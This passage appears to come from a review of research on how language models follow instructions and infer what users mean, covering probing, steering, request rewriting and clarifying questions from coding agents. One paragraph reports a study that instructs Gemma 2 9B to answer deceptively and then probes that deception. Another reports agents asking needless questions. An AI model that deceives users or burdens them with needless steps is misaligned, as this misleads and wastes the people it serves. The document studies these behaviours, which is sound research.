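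"Hard" here combines deeper nesting, more branches, more calls to other procedures and greater length, so the drop can't be attributed to conditions alone. In most errors, the model took the wrong branch or repeated a step the wrong number of times, lost track of a value, or misread the instruction. Models rarely left out a required part or did things in the wrong order. This suggests that they usually identified the parts of the procedure but made mistakes carrying it out, although the errors were sorted with help from another language model, GPT-4.1. Claude Sonnet 4 also did much better when it could reason before answering, following 69.7% of the instructions compared with 43.9% when it could not.

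### Ten versions of the same instruction

None of these benchmarks shows whether a model that follows an instruction would still follow it if the wording changed slightly. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, using 541 instructions from an existing benchmark, IFEval. The instructions contain requirements that software can check, such as writing a blog post about sleep in at least 400 words. These requirements are mostly about format, so the test covers changes in wording rather than if-then rules.

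A language model wrote nine variants of each instruction, and another model checked them for errors. Three variants rephrased the instruction. Three added a compatible demand, such as a blank line between paragraphs, which did not count towards the score. The other three changed a detail of the requirement or the task, for example from "at least 400 words" to "around 450 words". The researchers then counted how often a model succeeded on every version in a group:

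| Model | Original only | Original and 3 rephrasings | Original and 3 with an added demand | Original and 3 with a changed detail | All 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.9% | 90.4% | 86.5% | 88.7% | 78.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.1% | 88.9% | 80.0% | 80.6% | 71.0% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 58.0% | 41.4% | 33.3% | 34.2% | 22.2% |

GPT-5 therefore followed all ten versions of about 82% of the original instructions it followed. Qwen3 0.6B, the smallest of the three models, did so for 38% of those it followed.

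These falls overstate the harm from rewording, because passing ten versions is harder than passing one even if wording makes no difference. If GPT-5 had failed 4.1% of the time on each version, independently, it would have passed all ten for only 66% of the instructions. It did better because its failures were concentrated in certain instructions. Comparing the kinds of variant is more useful, because each group contains four versions. Rephrasing did the least harm for all three models, and adding a demand did more, even though nobody checked whether the model had met it.

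### Conditions, demands or wording

Of the three possible causes of failure, the number of demands has the most consistent evidence. More requirements lowered success in the video benchmark even without any conditions, and Dong and colleagues found that one extra demand did more harm than new wording. Rewording can also change a model's responses, but this seems to be the smaller problem for a strong model such as GPT-5, at least when the new wording is clear and complete.

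The evidence against conditionals themselves is weaker. Small models followed a single rule about a number almost perfectly, at least with worked examples. The large losses appeared when a model had to compare several branches and judge them from a video, a task closer to robot navigation than to a chatbot reading a message. Researchers could test how much of the loss comes from the conditional itself by giving a model the same branches with a written list of what happens in the video. If it still chose the wrong branch, misperceiving the video could not be the reason.

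## Intent that a model represents and does not act on

It is harder to check whether a model understood what a speaker wanted than whether it saw a keyboard in a video. Researchers can ask the model about the keyboard, but they usually judge its understanding of intent from its reply, which can miss the point even when the model understood. For example, the scores of Chen and colleagues' email agents did not establish whether the agents had understood the intent.

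In the preprint *They Infer What You Meant*, Kwon (2026), an independent researcher, looked for the speaker's intent in the internal states of small open models and compared it with the models' replies. Kwon concludes that when a model's reply misses the intent, the model has usually inferred it but failed to act on it.

### The same sentence with two purposes

In Kwon's messages, people present something they have made and want either recognition or criticism. Both messages in one pair end "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now." Only the opening differs:

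| What the sender wants | Opening |
|---|---|
| Recognition | "I don't usually share what I make, but I'm proud of this one." |
| Criticism | "Be blunt, I'd rather hear the flaws now than after I publish." |

Eight openings of each kind and 60 objects gave 120 messages. Kwon recorded the values in the models' layers just before the reply began. The words leading up to that point are the same in both messages, so any difference in the recorded values must come from the opening.

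A *linear probe* is a formula that predicts a label from such values. It multiplies each value by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. For a model with only two values, a probe might compute 2 × the first − 3 × the second and predict "criticism" whenever the total is above zero. Researchers find the weights by fitting the formula to labelled examples. The weights define a *direction*, a pattern of changes to the values that moves the total from one label towards the other.

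A model has so many values that a probe can fit 120 examples by accident, so Kwon also trained probes on shuffled labels. These reached at most 61% accuracy at the layers listed in the paper. A probe could also learn particular phrases instead of the intent, so Kwon trained it on seven pairs of openings and tested it on the eighth. A *bag-of-words* classifier, which uses only word counts, scored 48% on the same test, about chance. This check matters because wording can reveal the label. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), which looks for signs of unanswerable questions inside models, reports that word counts alone could separate some of its test sets.

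The probe's accuracy in Qwen2.5-3B was 74% at layer 6, 94% at layer 18 and 100% at layer 24 of 36. It also reached 100% in the other five models in the main comparison. It reached 99% in two models that Kwon tested before instruction training, so those models had apparently learned the distinction from ordinary text.

The criticism openings contain a command and the recognition openings do not, so the probe might have detected only the command. Kwon replaced the recognition openings with requests such as "please just celebrate this with me". In four models, the probe still reached at least 95% at its best layer, compared with 69% for word counts.

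Kwon also tested intent that the sender only implies. Saying a birdhouse is "a birthday present for my mom" suggests a wish for appreciation, and saying it is "going in my portfolio" suggests a wish for scrutiny. The probe identified the implied wish correctly in 87% to 95% of cases across the six models. Predictions based on word counts were correct in 65% of cases, so the wording revealed part of the answer.

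Messages about birthday presents are also warmer in tone than messages about portfolios, so the probe might have detected warmth rather than intent. A probe trained only on warm messages and tested on neutral ones was 83% accurate in Qwen2.5-3B but 63% accurate in Llama 3.1 8B, where guessing would give 50%. The evidence that models infer unstated intent is therefore weaker than the evidence that they represent intent expressed in the opening.

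### What the models replied

Kwon counted a reply as respecting the wish for recognition if it offered no feedback, criticism or help. Qwen2.5-3B respected the wish in 65% of its replies. In one reply that failed, it wrote that it would "love to read your short story and provide feedback". Kwon scored the replies using a list of phrases, and the scores agreed with the majority of three human raters on 88% of a sample of 60 replies.

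Some of these offers may have been reasonable. The senders mention a short story or a birdhouse without including it, so a model that offers to read the story is partly responding to not having it. Kwon also assigned the intents when writing the messages, and nobody asked other people what such a sender would want. A proud maker may welcome both praise and a suggestion, and the paper accepts that a gentle note can be the right reply.

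The models also acted on the intent some of the time. The three models with a clear gap gave feedback in 68% to 80% of replies when the user asked for criticism, compared with 35% to 43% when the user wanted recognition.

### Shifting the internal state

To test whether the intent could have more influence, Kwon used *steering*, which adds a direction to a model's internal state while it writes. Adding the direction for recognition at layer 30 of Qwen2.5-3B raised the share of replies without feedback to 82% at half strength and 98% at full strength. The table compares this with instructions in the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions:

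| What Qwen2.5-3B received | Replies without feedback |
|---|---|
| The message alone | 65% |
| A vague instruction to consider what the person is looking for | 45% |
| An explicit instruction about the intent | 93% |
| Steering, with no instruction | 98% |
| Steering and the explicit instruction | 100% |

The difference between steering and the explicit instruction could be due to chance. The instruction's success shows that the model could act on the sender's wish once the wish was stated explicitly. The instruction is also more practical than steering because it doesn't require access to the model's internals. Kwon does not report how the models replied when the senders themselves wrote "please just celebrate this with me", which would show whether users can get the response they want without someone else adding an instruction.

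The vague instruction increased the unwanted behaviour. Kwon thinks the model took it as permission to help. A developer who tells a model to "think about what the user really wants" may therefore see the same effect, although this result comes from one wording and one small model.

Only three of the six models left much room for steering to help:

| Model | Replies without feedback, default | Replies without feedback, steered |
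|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 65% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60% | 95% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 82% | 90% |
| Mistral 7B | 88% | 92% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 93% | 96% |

Size does not explain the split, because Mistral 7B and the even smaller Phi-3.5-mini had little or no gap. All six models are small by current standards. The test requires access to a model's internal states, so outside researchers cannot run it on closed models.

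Steering also overrode explicit requests for blunt criticism. When Kwon applied the same shift to messages that made such requests, feedback fell from 77% to 7% and from 80% to 12% in the two smaller Qwen models, and from 68% to 42% in Llama 3.1 8B. A system that always applied this shift would replace one failure to respect the sender's wishes with another.

The effect was also only slightly larger than that of the most effective random shift. On 24 messages, Kwon counted how many more replies offered feedback when the shift pointed towards criticism than when it pointed towards recognition. In Qwen2.5-3B, the intent direction gave a difference of 14 replies, and the most effective of 48 random directions gave 13. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 16 and 15. When Qwen2.5-3B wrote longer replies, the difference fell to 4, because the model began by acknowledging the work and then went back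 to offering feedback.

Other contrasts gave mixed results. Steering worked in Qwen2.5-3B for the contrast between wanting to vent and wanting a solution. When senders implied whether they wanted support or practical help, the probe identified the intent 71% to 86% of the time, but steering did no better than random shifts. Even this contrast is much narrower than the range of things people want from an assistant.

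### Whether a readable signal counts as understanding

The standard objection to probes is that they show what a researcher can extract from a model, which may differ from what the model uses. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for studying models' internals, notes that a state can contain information left over from earlier processing that later steps never use. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports an example from a model that counts objects in images. In the final layers, a probe could read the count from the parts of the state corresponding to the objects, but those parts no longer influenced the answer. In the middle layers, the same parts influenced the answer, although a probe could barely read the count from them.

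Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, measured this mismatch in Gemma 2 9B, which was told to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They split the model's internal state into thousands of components, then ranked these by how close they lay to a probe's direction and, separately, by how much they affected the answer. The top of the two rankings overlapped by only about 12%. Removing components that ranked highly on both lists changed up to 27% of answers, compared with 6% for the same number of components that ranked highly only for the probe. In a stricter test, where they chose the components using half of the questions and removed them on the other half, the figures were 12% and 9%.

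Researchers usually answer the objection by changing the information and checking whether the behaviour changes with it, as *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) recommends. Kwon's steering experiment does this by pushing the state in a certain direction, but that does not show what the direction does in normal use. Removing the direction would be a better test, which Kwon's paper does not report. If feedback then became equally common after both kinds of message, the model had been using the direction, whereas unchanged replies would mean it had not.

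It is also unclear whether the shift changes how the model represents the intent or only suppresses feedback. Kwon argues against mere suppression because the intent direction is almost at right angles to the direction that separates replies with feedback from replies without it. But Tiwari and colleagues' results are a reason not to rely on geometry alone, and both explanations predict what happened in the two Qwen models, where the shift suppressed nearly all feedback, wanted or not.

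Whether the probe results amount to understanding also depends on what counts as understanding. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three senses in which researchers say a system represents something. Its internal state may carry the information, hold it in a form the system could use, or affect what the system does. For example, a rat's brain might carry details of the texture of a maze's walls that don't affect the rat's route to the food. Kwon's probe finds intent in a form the model could use, and the difference in default replies suggests the model does use some of it.

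*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) sets a stricter standard, under which a state represents something only if the model uses the information and the state can be wrong. By that standard, a model would not represent an intent that never affected its reply. The office worker waiting for her parcel needs her intent to at least affect the reply. A developer may still care about unused information, since a model that already carries the intent might need less training to act on it.

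### When the signal is hard to use

A medical experiment on one of the same models shows that it can be hard to improve a model's answers using a signal that a probe can read. *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B on 400 patient cases, of which 144 described a hazard, such as a dangerous drug interaction. The model's replies flagged 45% of the hazards. A linear probe on the model's activations scored a hazardous case above a harmless one 98.2% of the time. The most successful steering attempt corrected 19 of the 79 missed hazards but caused the model to miss 4 of the 65 it had previously flagged.

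Basu and colleagues describe a 53-point gap between what the model knows and what it does, but they calculate it by subtracting one kind of measure from another. The 45% depends on how readily the model raises an alarm, while the probe's score depends only on how the probe ranks the cases. The probe may also have picked up on differences in how the cases were written. A doctor invented 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages. A probe that detected only whether a case was invented or real would score about 83%. Kwon's paired messages guard better against this kind of shortcut because they use shared endings and held-out openings.

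In *Do LLMs “Know” Internally When They Follow Instructions?*, Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues (2024) also got only small gains from steering, which raised the share of successful replies by 2 to 6 percentage points. They probed four older models just before each reply to predict whether the model would follow a simple instruction, such as avoiding certain words. The probes worked on new tasks but were close to chance on new types of instruction. The direction they steered along was more closely related to a prompt's phrasing than to the task's difficulty, which may explain why rewording an instruction can help even when it adds no information.

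### Inferring one thing and doing another

Other researchers have compared what models infer with what they do, without looking at internal states. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) offers three possible explanations for gaps between the two. The model may lack the ability, have the ability but not use it unless prompted, or hold the right information without any connection between that information and its choice of action.

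*SimpleToM* (2024) tested whether models can work out what a character in a short story knows and then predict what the character will do. In an invented example, a man takes a sealed carton of sour milk to the till. A model may correctly answer that he doesn't know the milk is sour and still predict that he will complain instead of paying. Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, ran this test on Llama 3.1 8B. The model correctly identified the characters' mental states 99.4% of the time and correctly predicted their behaviour 28.9% of the time.

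Each question had two possible answers, so the model did much worse than guessing. Perhaps it predicted what somebody who knew all the facts would do. A reminder of the character's mental state raised its accuracy to 63.2%, so lack of ability cannot explain the whole gap. Saxena and colleagues found much smaller gaps on another benchmark. These tests also concern characters in stories, not the person giving the instruction.

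Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested ten older models on questions that people might ask a chatbot. One was "Where did fighting happen in WWI?", which could be about a continent, a front or a single battle. When the researchers asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. When the researchers only asked for an answer, no model sought clarification on more than about 5% of the ambiguous questions. But most models also called many clear questions ambiguous, so they were worse at recognising ambiguity than 60% to 80% suggests.

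Feng, Ma and Chersoni (2026), in *Know It, Act on It*, tested whether systems act on the user preferences and personal facts they can recall, using 1,000 of them. For example, a user might mention hay fever in one conversation. Later, the question "Do I have any seasonal allergies?" would test recall, and a request for a place and packing list for a spring picnic would test action. The best of 16 systems acted on no more than about two-thirds of the facts it could recall. Systems were worst at acting on health and therapy information, where a mistake could do the most harm.

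Users often revealed these facts only through their behaviour, for example by asking for tablets that would not make them sleepy. In such cases, Claude 4.6 Sonnet recalled the fact 80.4% of the time and acted on 62.3% of the facts it recalled, so the user benefited only about half the time.

Stronger models can make the opposite mistake. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, on requests where a known preference should guide the answer in one situation but not in another. In one example, the user drinks only hand-poured coffee but, in the second situation, has only enough credit for the self-serve urn. Claude Opus 5 chose the right reply from a list in both situations, but when it wrote its own, it advised the user to skip the urn and get coffee somewhere else later.

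Across the eight models, both written replies suited their situations in only 3.6% to 18.3% of pairs. Even among pairs where the models had picked the right replies from the list, they followed the preference in both situations at least 71% of the time. Lu and colleagues excluded replies that covered both possibilities, though users might have found some of these replies helpful, and had another language model judge the rest. Still, the result shows that current frontier models can recognise a suitable reply and then write an unsuitable one. Pushing a model to use more of what it knows about a user would help with the forgotten hay fever but make the coffee advice worse.

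## Rewriting requests, asking back and training on everyday language

In Kwon's experiment, an explicit instruction got a small model to respect most senders' wish for recognition, but someone first had to work out that wish and write the instruction. Every way of getting a system to do what people mean by their everyday requests requires similar work from someone. Users can write for the machine, a translator can rewrite their requests, the system can ask them a question, or developers can train the model on everyday language.

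### One request, four remedies

An office worker might ask a robot, "Could you maybe get the parcel from the post room?" She wants the keyboard she ordered, but two parcels there have her name on them, one from a keyboard supplier and one from a bookshop.

| Remedy | What happens to the request | Who does the work | Does she get the keyboard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| She writes for the machine | She types "Go to the post room. Pick up the parcel from the keyboard supplier. Bring it to desk 14." | The user, every time | Yes, but only if she realises that two parcels have come |
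| A translator changes the style | It produces "Collect the parcel from the post room." | The system | Only by luck |
| A translator adds information | It finds the keyboard order in her email and adds the supplier's name | The system, once somebody gives it access to her email | Probably, though she might have wanted the books |
| The robot asks | It asks "The one from the keyboard supplier or the one from the bookshop?" | The user, who must be there to answer | Yes |
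| Developers train the robot on everyday requests | It recognises "Could you maybe" as a request and "about ten metres I think" as an estimate | The developers, before anyone uses the robot | Only by luck, unless it also learned to check or ask |

The translator has two rows because rewriting a request can mean changing its style or adding information to it.

### Users who learn what works

People can get much better results by adapting to a system, whether through formal notation, single robot commands or trial and error. *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2024) reports a December 2023 experiment in which 1,893 people tried to reproduce a picture by describing it to an image generator. The researchers randomly assigned them to DALL-E 2 or its more capable successor, DALL-E 3, without telling them which. Each person wrote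 at least ten prompts and could see the images from earlier prompts.

People using DALL-E 3 got closer to the picture than people using DALL-E 2. When the researchers ran the DALL-E 2 users' prompts through DALL-E 3, they got 51% of the improvement. The other 49% came from the different prompts people wrote when they had the better model. People at all skill levels benefited from adapting their prompts.

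A third group used DALL-E 3 with its default setting, where GPT-4 silently rewrote each prompt, usually by adding detail. The rewriting erased 58% of the improvement. GPT-4 was not given the target picture, so any detail it added was a guess. The rewriting may also have made it harder for people to learn from trial and error, because the image no longer depended only on their own words.

This setting favoured adaptation because participants could see the target and quickly judge every attempt against it. They also worked for a median of 22 minutes on one picture, far more effort than most people would put into an everyday request.

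### Changing the style of messages or of training data

Customers also write more bluntly to chatbots than to human agents, though not necessarily in a way that suits the machine. *Mind the Gap* (Zhang and Yu, 2025), a study from Amazon, used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to rate customers' messages to both on six qualities. Messages to human agents scored 14.5% higher for politeness, 5.3% higher for grammar and 1.4% higher for variety of vocabulary. Informativeness, clarity and emotional intensity did not differ significantly. The study did not randomly assign customers to a human or a chatbot, so some of the difference may reflect the kinds of problem they had.

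The difference in style could matter because companies often build chatbots from past conversations with human agents. Zhang and Yu trained Mistral-7B, a small open model, to label each customer's message with an "intent" from a fixed list of categories. They trained it on about 13,000 opening messages to human agents and tested it on 1,357 real messages to chatbots.

They then had Claude rewrite the training messages in two styles. A polite enquiry about flights and hotels for a trip to Paris became "paris next month. flights hotels?" in the minimal style and a formal request with a greeting and thanks in the enriched style. Separately, they left the training messages unchanged and had Claude rewrite incoming messages that scored low on politeness, grammar or vocabulary, so they sounded more like messages to a human agent.

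| What the researchers changed | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Trained on minimal versions only | −2.6% |
| Trained on enriched versions only | −1.8% |
| Trained on the originals and both kinds of rewriting | +2.9% |
| Trained on the originals, rewrote incoming messages | −1.9% |

Zhang and Yu conclude that models need to be trained on varied styles, and that rewriting messages at the time of use may remove cues to what the customer wants. In their Paris example, Claude was told to preserve the meaning, but its enriched version changed a "trip" to a "vacation" and "good" options to "the best deals". A system that sorts business travel from holidays could then choose the wrong category.

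The evidence for varied training is less clear. The combined set contained up to three versions of each message, so the model may have benefited from extra training examples as well as variety. The minimal versions also exaggerated how people write to chatbots. They scored 15.8% below the originals for grammar and 12.8% below for vocabulary, whereas the real differences were about 5% and 1%, so their poor result doesn't show that training on customers' actual chatbot messages would fail.

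All these effects are small. The data are private and the paper gives only relative changes, but if the original model was right 80% of the time, mixed training would add about 31 correct answers across the 1,357 test messages and rewriting would lose about 21. The paper marks only the gain as statistically significant. Larger models that have already learned from many kinds of writing might show no effect.

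### What a rewriter can add

A rewriter that sees only the message can't find out anything more about what the speaker wants. An inequality from information theory expresses this limit exactly. If I stands for mutual information (how much one thing helps to predict another), G for the speaker's goal, M for the message and R for a rewriting made from M alone, then:

> I(G; R) ≤ I(G; M)

If the two parcels are equally likely, the office worker's message leaves one bit of uncertainty, as much as a coin toss, and restyling the message doesn't reduce it. A rewriter that also sees her situation S, such as the orders in her email, can do better, because I(G; M, S) is at least as large as I(G; M). An email that made the keyboard 95% likely would cut the uncertainty to about 0.29 bits.

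Restyling a request can still help a weak system use information already in the words, as it did for some of the household planners. A rewriter's general knowledge may help in the same way, but it cannot reveal which of two parcels the speaker means.

*Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) uses a physical demonstration as the extra information. In its example, a robot arm carries a mug past a laptop and a person. The user says "Stay away" and demonstrates a path that bends round the laptop. The instruction leaves out what to avoid, and the path alone could also mean that the user wants the robot to keep close to the person. A language model receives the instruction, the demonstrated path and the shortest path between the same two points, and infers a fuller instruction that explains the detour, here "Stay away from the laptop."

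A language model then marks each detail of the scene with a 1 if it matters to the instruction and a 0 if it doesn't. The system uses these marks to train a *reward function*, which scores how well the robot's behaviour suits the user. For each detail, training adds a penalty:

> penalty = (1 − mark) × |score after changing the detail − original score|

Suppose the person has a mark of 0, but shifting their position changes the score from 0.8 to 0.5. The penalty is 0.3, which pushes the function to ignore the person. Shifting the laptop, which has a mark of 1, adds no penalty, so the function can keep responding to it.

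The clarifying step found the right instruction 76.4% of the time in simulated tests with six simple preferences. It also raised the share of details the model marked as relevant that were in fact relevant, from 53% with the vague instructions to 71%, compared with 79% when instructions were clear from the start. The best-known result, that the method needs up to 4.7 times fewer demonstrations than an earlier one, comes from tests with clear instructions, so it measures the benefit of the marks and not of clarification.

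The method saves the user from spelling out the instruction but requires a demonstration. For trials on a real robot arm, two experts recorded 1,200 demonstrations covering 50 preferences. (MIT AeroAstro's news article *LLMs help robots understand vague instructions and focus on key details* gives the number of demonstrations as 50.) That effort makes sense for a preference that will apply to many later tasks, but not for fetching one parcel.

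Earlier conversation is an easier source of information. In *Conversational User-AI Intervention*, Sarkar, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues (2025) took real chatbot conversations in which a reply had disappointed the user. A model rewrote the user's prompt using the conversation so far, and a chatbot answered the new version. With GPT-4o in both roles, the new reply beat the original in 78% of conversations with fewer than five turns and 83% of longer ones. With GPT-4o mini, the figures were 68% and 81%. This fits the idea that a rewriter does better with more context.

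The win rates are weaker evidence about rewriting, because the researchers chose replies that users had disliked, and a second attempt would often look better even with the same prompt. The win rates also depended heavily on which chatbot wrote the new replies. When Llama 3 8B rewrote the prompts, the new replies won 36% of comparisons if Llama also wrote them and 59% if GPT-4o did. GPT-4o judged all these comparisons, although the researchers report that human judges gave consistent results.

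Adding material does not always add information. *CEMIR vs. FISER* (Hosseynzadeh, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of interpreting requests to a robot, such as "hand me the dusty one". Each of the 400 test cases describes in text what is in a house and what a person has been doing, then gives the person's request. FISER has a language model reason first about the person's goal and then about the robot's action. CEMIR instead adds a written scene and a generated picture for each of the person's actions.

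GPT-5 found the right object in 28.7% of attempts with FISER and 29.1% with CEMIR, and none of the four models showed a significant difference between the two approaches at any level of difficulty. CEMIR's pictures came from the same text the model already had, so they could not add evidence about the person's goal. A photograph of the actual room might have helped if the text had left something out, but in this test the text described every relevant object.

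Neither approach worked well on vague requests. The four models' average success rate fell from about 60% on literal requests to 6% when even the person's earlier actions did not make clear what they wanted. In the hardest cases, a system has to know the person's preferences or ask about them.

### When coding agents ask

Many models do not ask questions even when they should. Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Ambig-SWE*, gave six models shortened descriptions of software problems and let them question a simulated user who had the full version. When instructed to ask questions, all six solved significantly more problems, by up to 74% in relative terms. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with full descriptions, while Llama 3.1 70B reached 54%. The simulated user also knew which files needed changing, which many people who report bugs would not know.

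In a second experiment, the models decided whether to ask questions. The table shows how often they failed to ask about a shortened description, and how often they asked about a complete one. The neutral prompt allowed questions, and the strong prompt described them as critical to success.

| Model | Missed, neutral | Needless, neutral | Missed, strong | Needless, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 8% | 18% | 3% |
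| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% | 0% | 10% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 46% | 6% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Strong encouragement to ask questions made both Claude models better at telling shortened descriptions from full ones, but Claude Sonnet 3.5 also began to ask many needless questions. Llama asked about nearly everything, and Qwen never asked. These models are now old, but the test was also easy, because the shortened descriptions had lost much of their detail and a single missing requirement would be harder to notice.

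Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Clar*, tested newer agents on 100 jobs based on real commissions from the freelance site Upwork, each worth at least $4,000. The agent receives an incomplete request, questions a simulated client and builds the software, which must pass every test. GPT-6 Astra did best, completing 67% of the jobs. The researchers tested two cheaper models under four conditions:

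| Model | No questions | Questions before coding only | Questions at any time | All requirements given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 26% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 13% | 71% |

The gain from asking is much larger than in the earlier experiments, partly because the tests run each program with fixed inputs and require outputs in a fixed form. The agent may have to learn those details from the client. A human client might accept any sensible choice, so an agent that never asked would probably satisfy more than 6% of real clients.

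Agents also stopped asking too soon. By the end of a typical conversation, they had fully obtained only 34% to 54% of the hidden requirements, depending on the model. Misunderstanding the answers was a smaller problem. When the client had fully explained a requirement, the agents later described it wrongly 3% to 6% of the time, although some described it incompletely more often than that.

Letting the agents ask questions during coding lowered success by 23 and 26 points. Li and colleagues suggest that late answers led the agents to confuse old assumptions with current requirements. The agents also understood fewer requirements by the end, so they may have put off important questions and never asked them. For now, a developer would do better to have these agents finish asking questions before they start coding.

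### Which questions are worth a user's time

Asking more questions does not reliably help. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), in *Asking What Matters*, trained a small model called CLARITI to question users before a separate agent began coding. Training rewarded questions that were new, specific to the problem, likely to matter and possible for the user to answer. "Share the stack trace" (the program's record of where it crashed) is easy to answer, but a typical user could not say in what order the program's internal components run. The same agent then attempted 250 problems with the answers each model had obtained:

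| Who asked | Questions per problem | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 22.4% |
| GPT-5 nano | 5.2 | 29.6% |
| GPT-5 | 5.1 | 35.6% |
| CLARITI | 3.0 | 36.8% |
| Nobody, full description given | 0 | 41.6% |

CLARITI leads GPT-5 by only three problems, which could easily be chance. Its advantage is that it got the same benefit while asking two fewer questions per problem. It combines asking back with training, since developers do extra work in training so that users have less to answer.

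The reason the training worked is less clear. Without the reward for answerable questions, success fell to 24.4%, and the researchers attribute the drop to unanswerable questions cluttering the agent's instructions. But GPT-5 nano's questions led to 29.6% success with the same share of answerable questions as that version, 34%, so something else about the questions must have mattered too.

The study also found that details of the error were more closely associated with success than the desired behaviour was, although the margins of error overlap. Kim and colleagues had found the desired behaviour most valuable, but they always gave their agents the problem statement, which already described what had gone wrong. An agent probably needs to ask about the error first if the user has only written "export is broken", and about the desired result if the user has pasted the error message.

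*CONTRA* (2026) describes a more direct way to choose questions. The system writes programs for different possible answers and asks only if the programs behave differently. In the paper's tests with four coding agents, this gave the best balance between missing necessary questions and asking needless ones. It saves the user's attention but requires generating and running extra programs.

An agent can also look for the answer before asking. In the *Ambig-SWE* experiments, Claude Sonnet 4 explored the code first and asked 4.0 questions per problem, while Qwen 3 Coder asked right away and needed 6.0 to get about as much information. Claude took an average of 75 steps when it could ask questions, up from 65 when it couldn't.

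The users in all three coding experiments were language models, which reply at once and don't lose patience. The office worker, by contrast, might be in a meeting when the robot needs an answer. If the robot checks the delivery records before it sets off, it can ask "The keyboard or the books?" while she is still at her desk.
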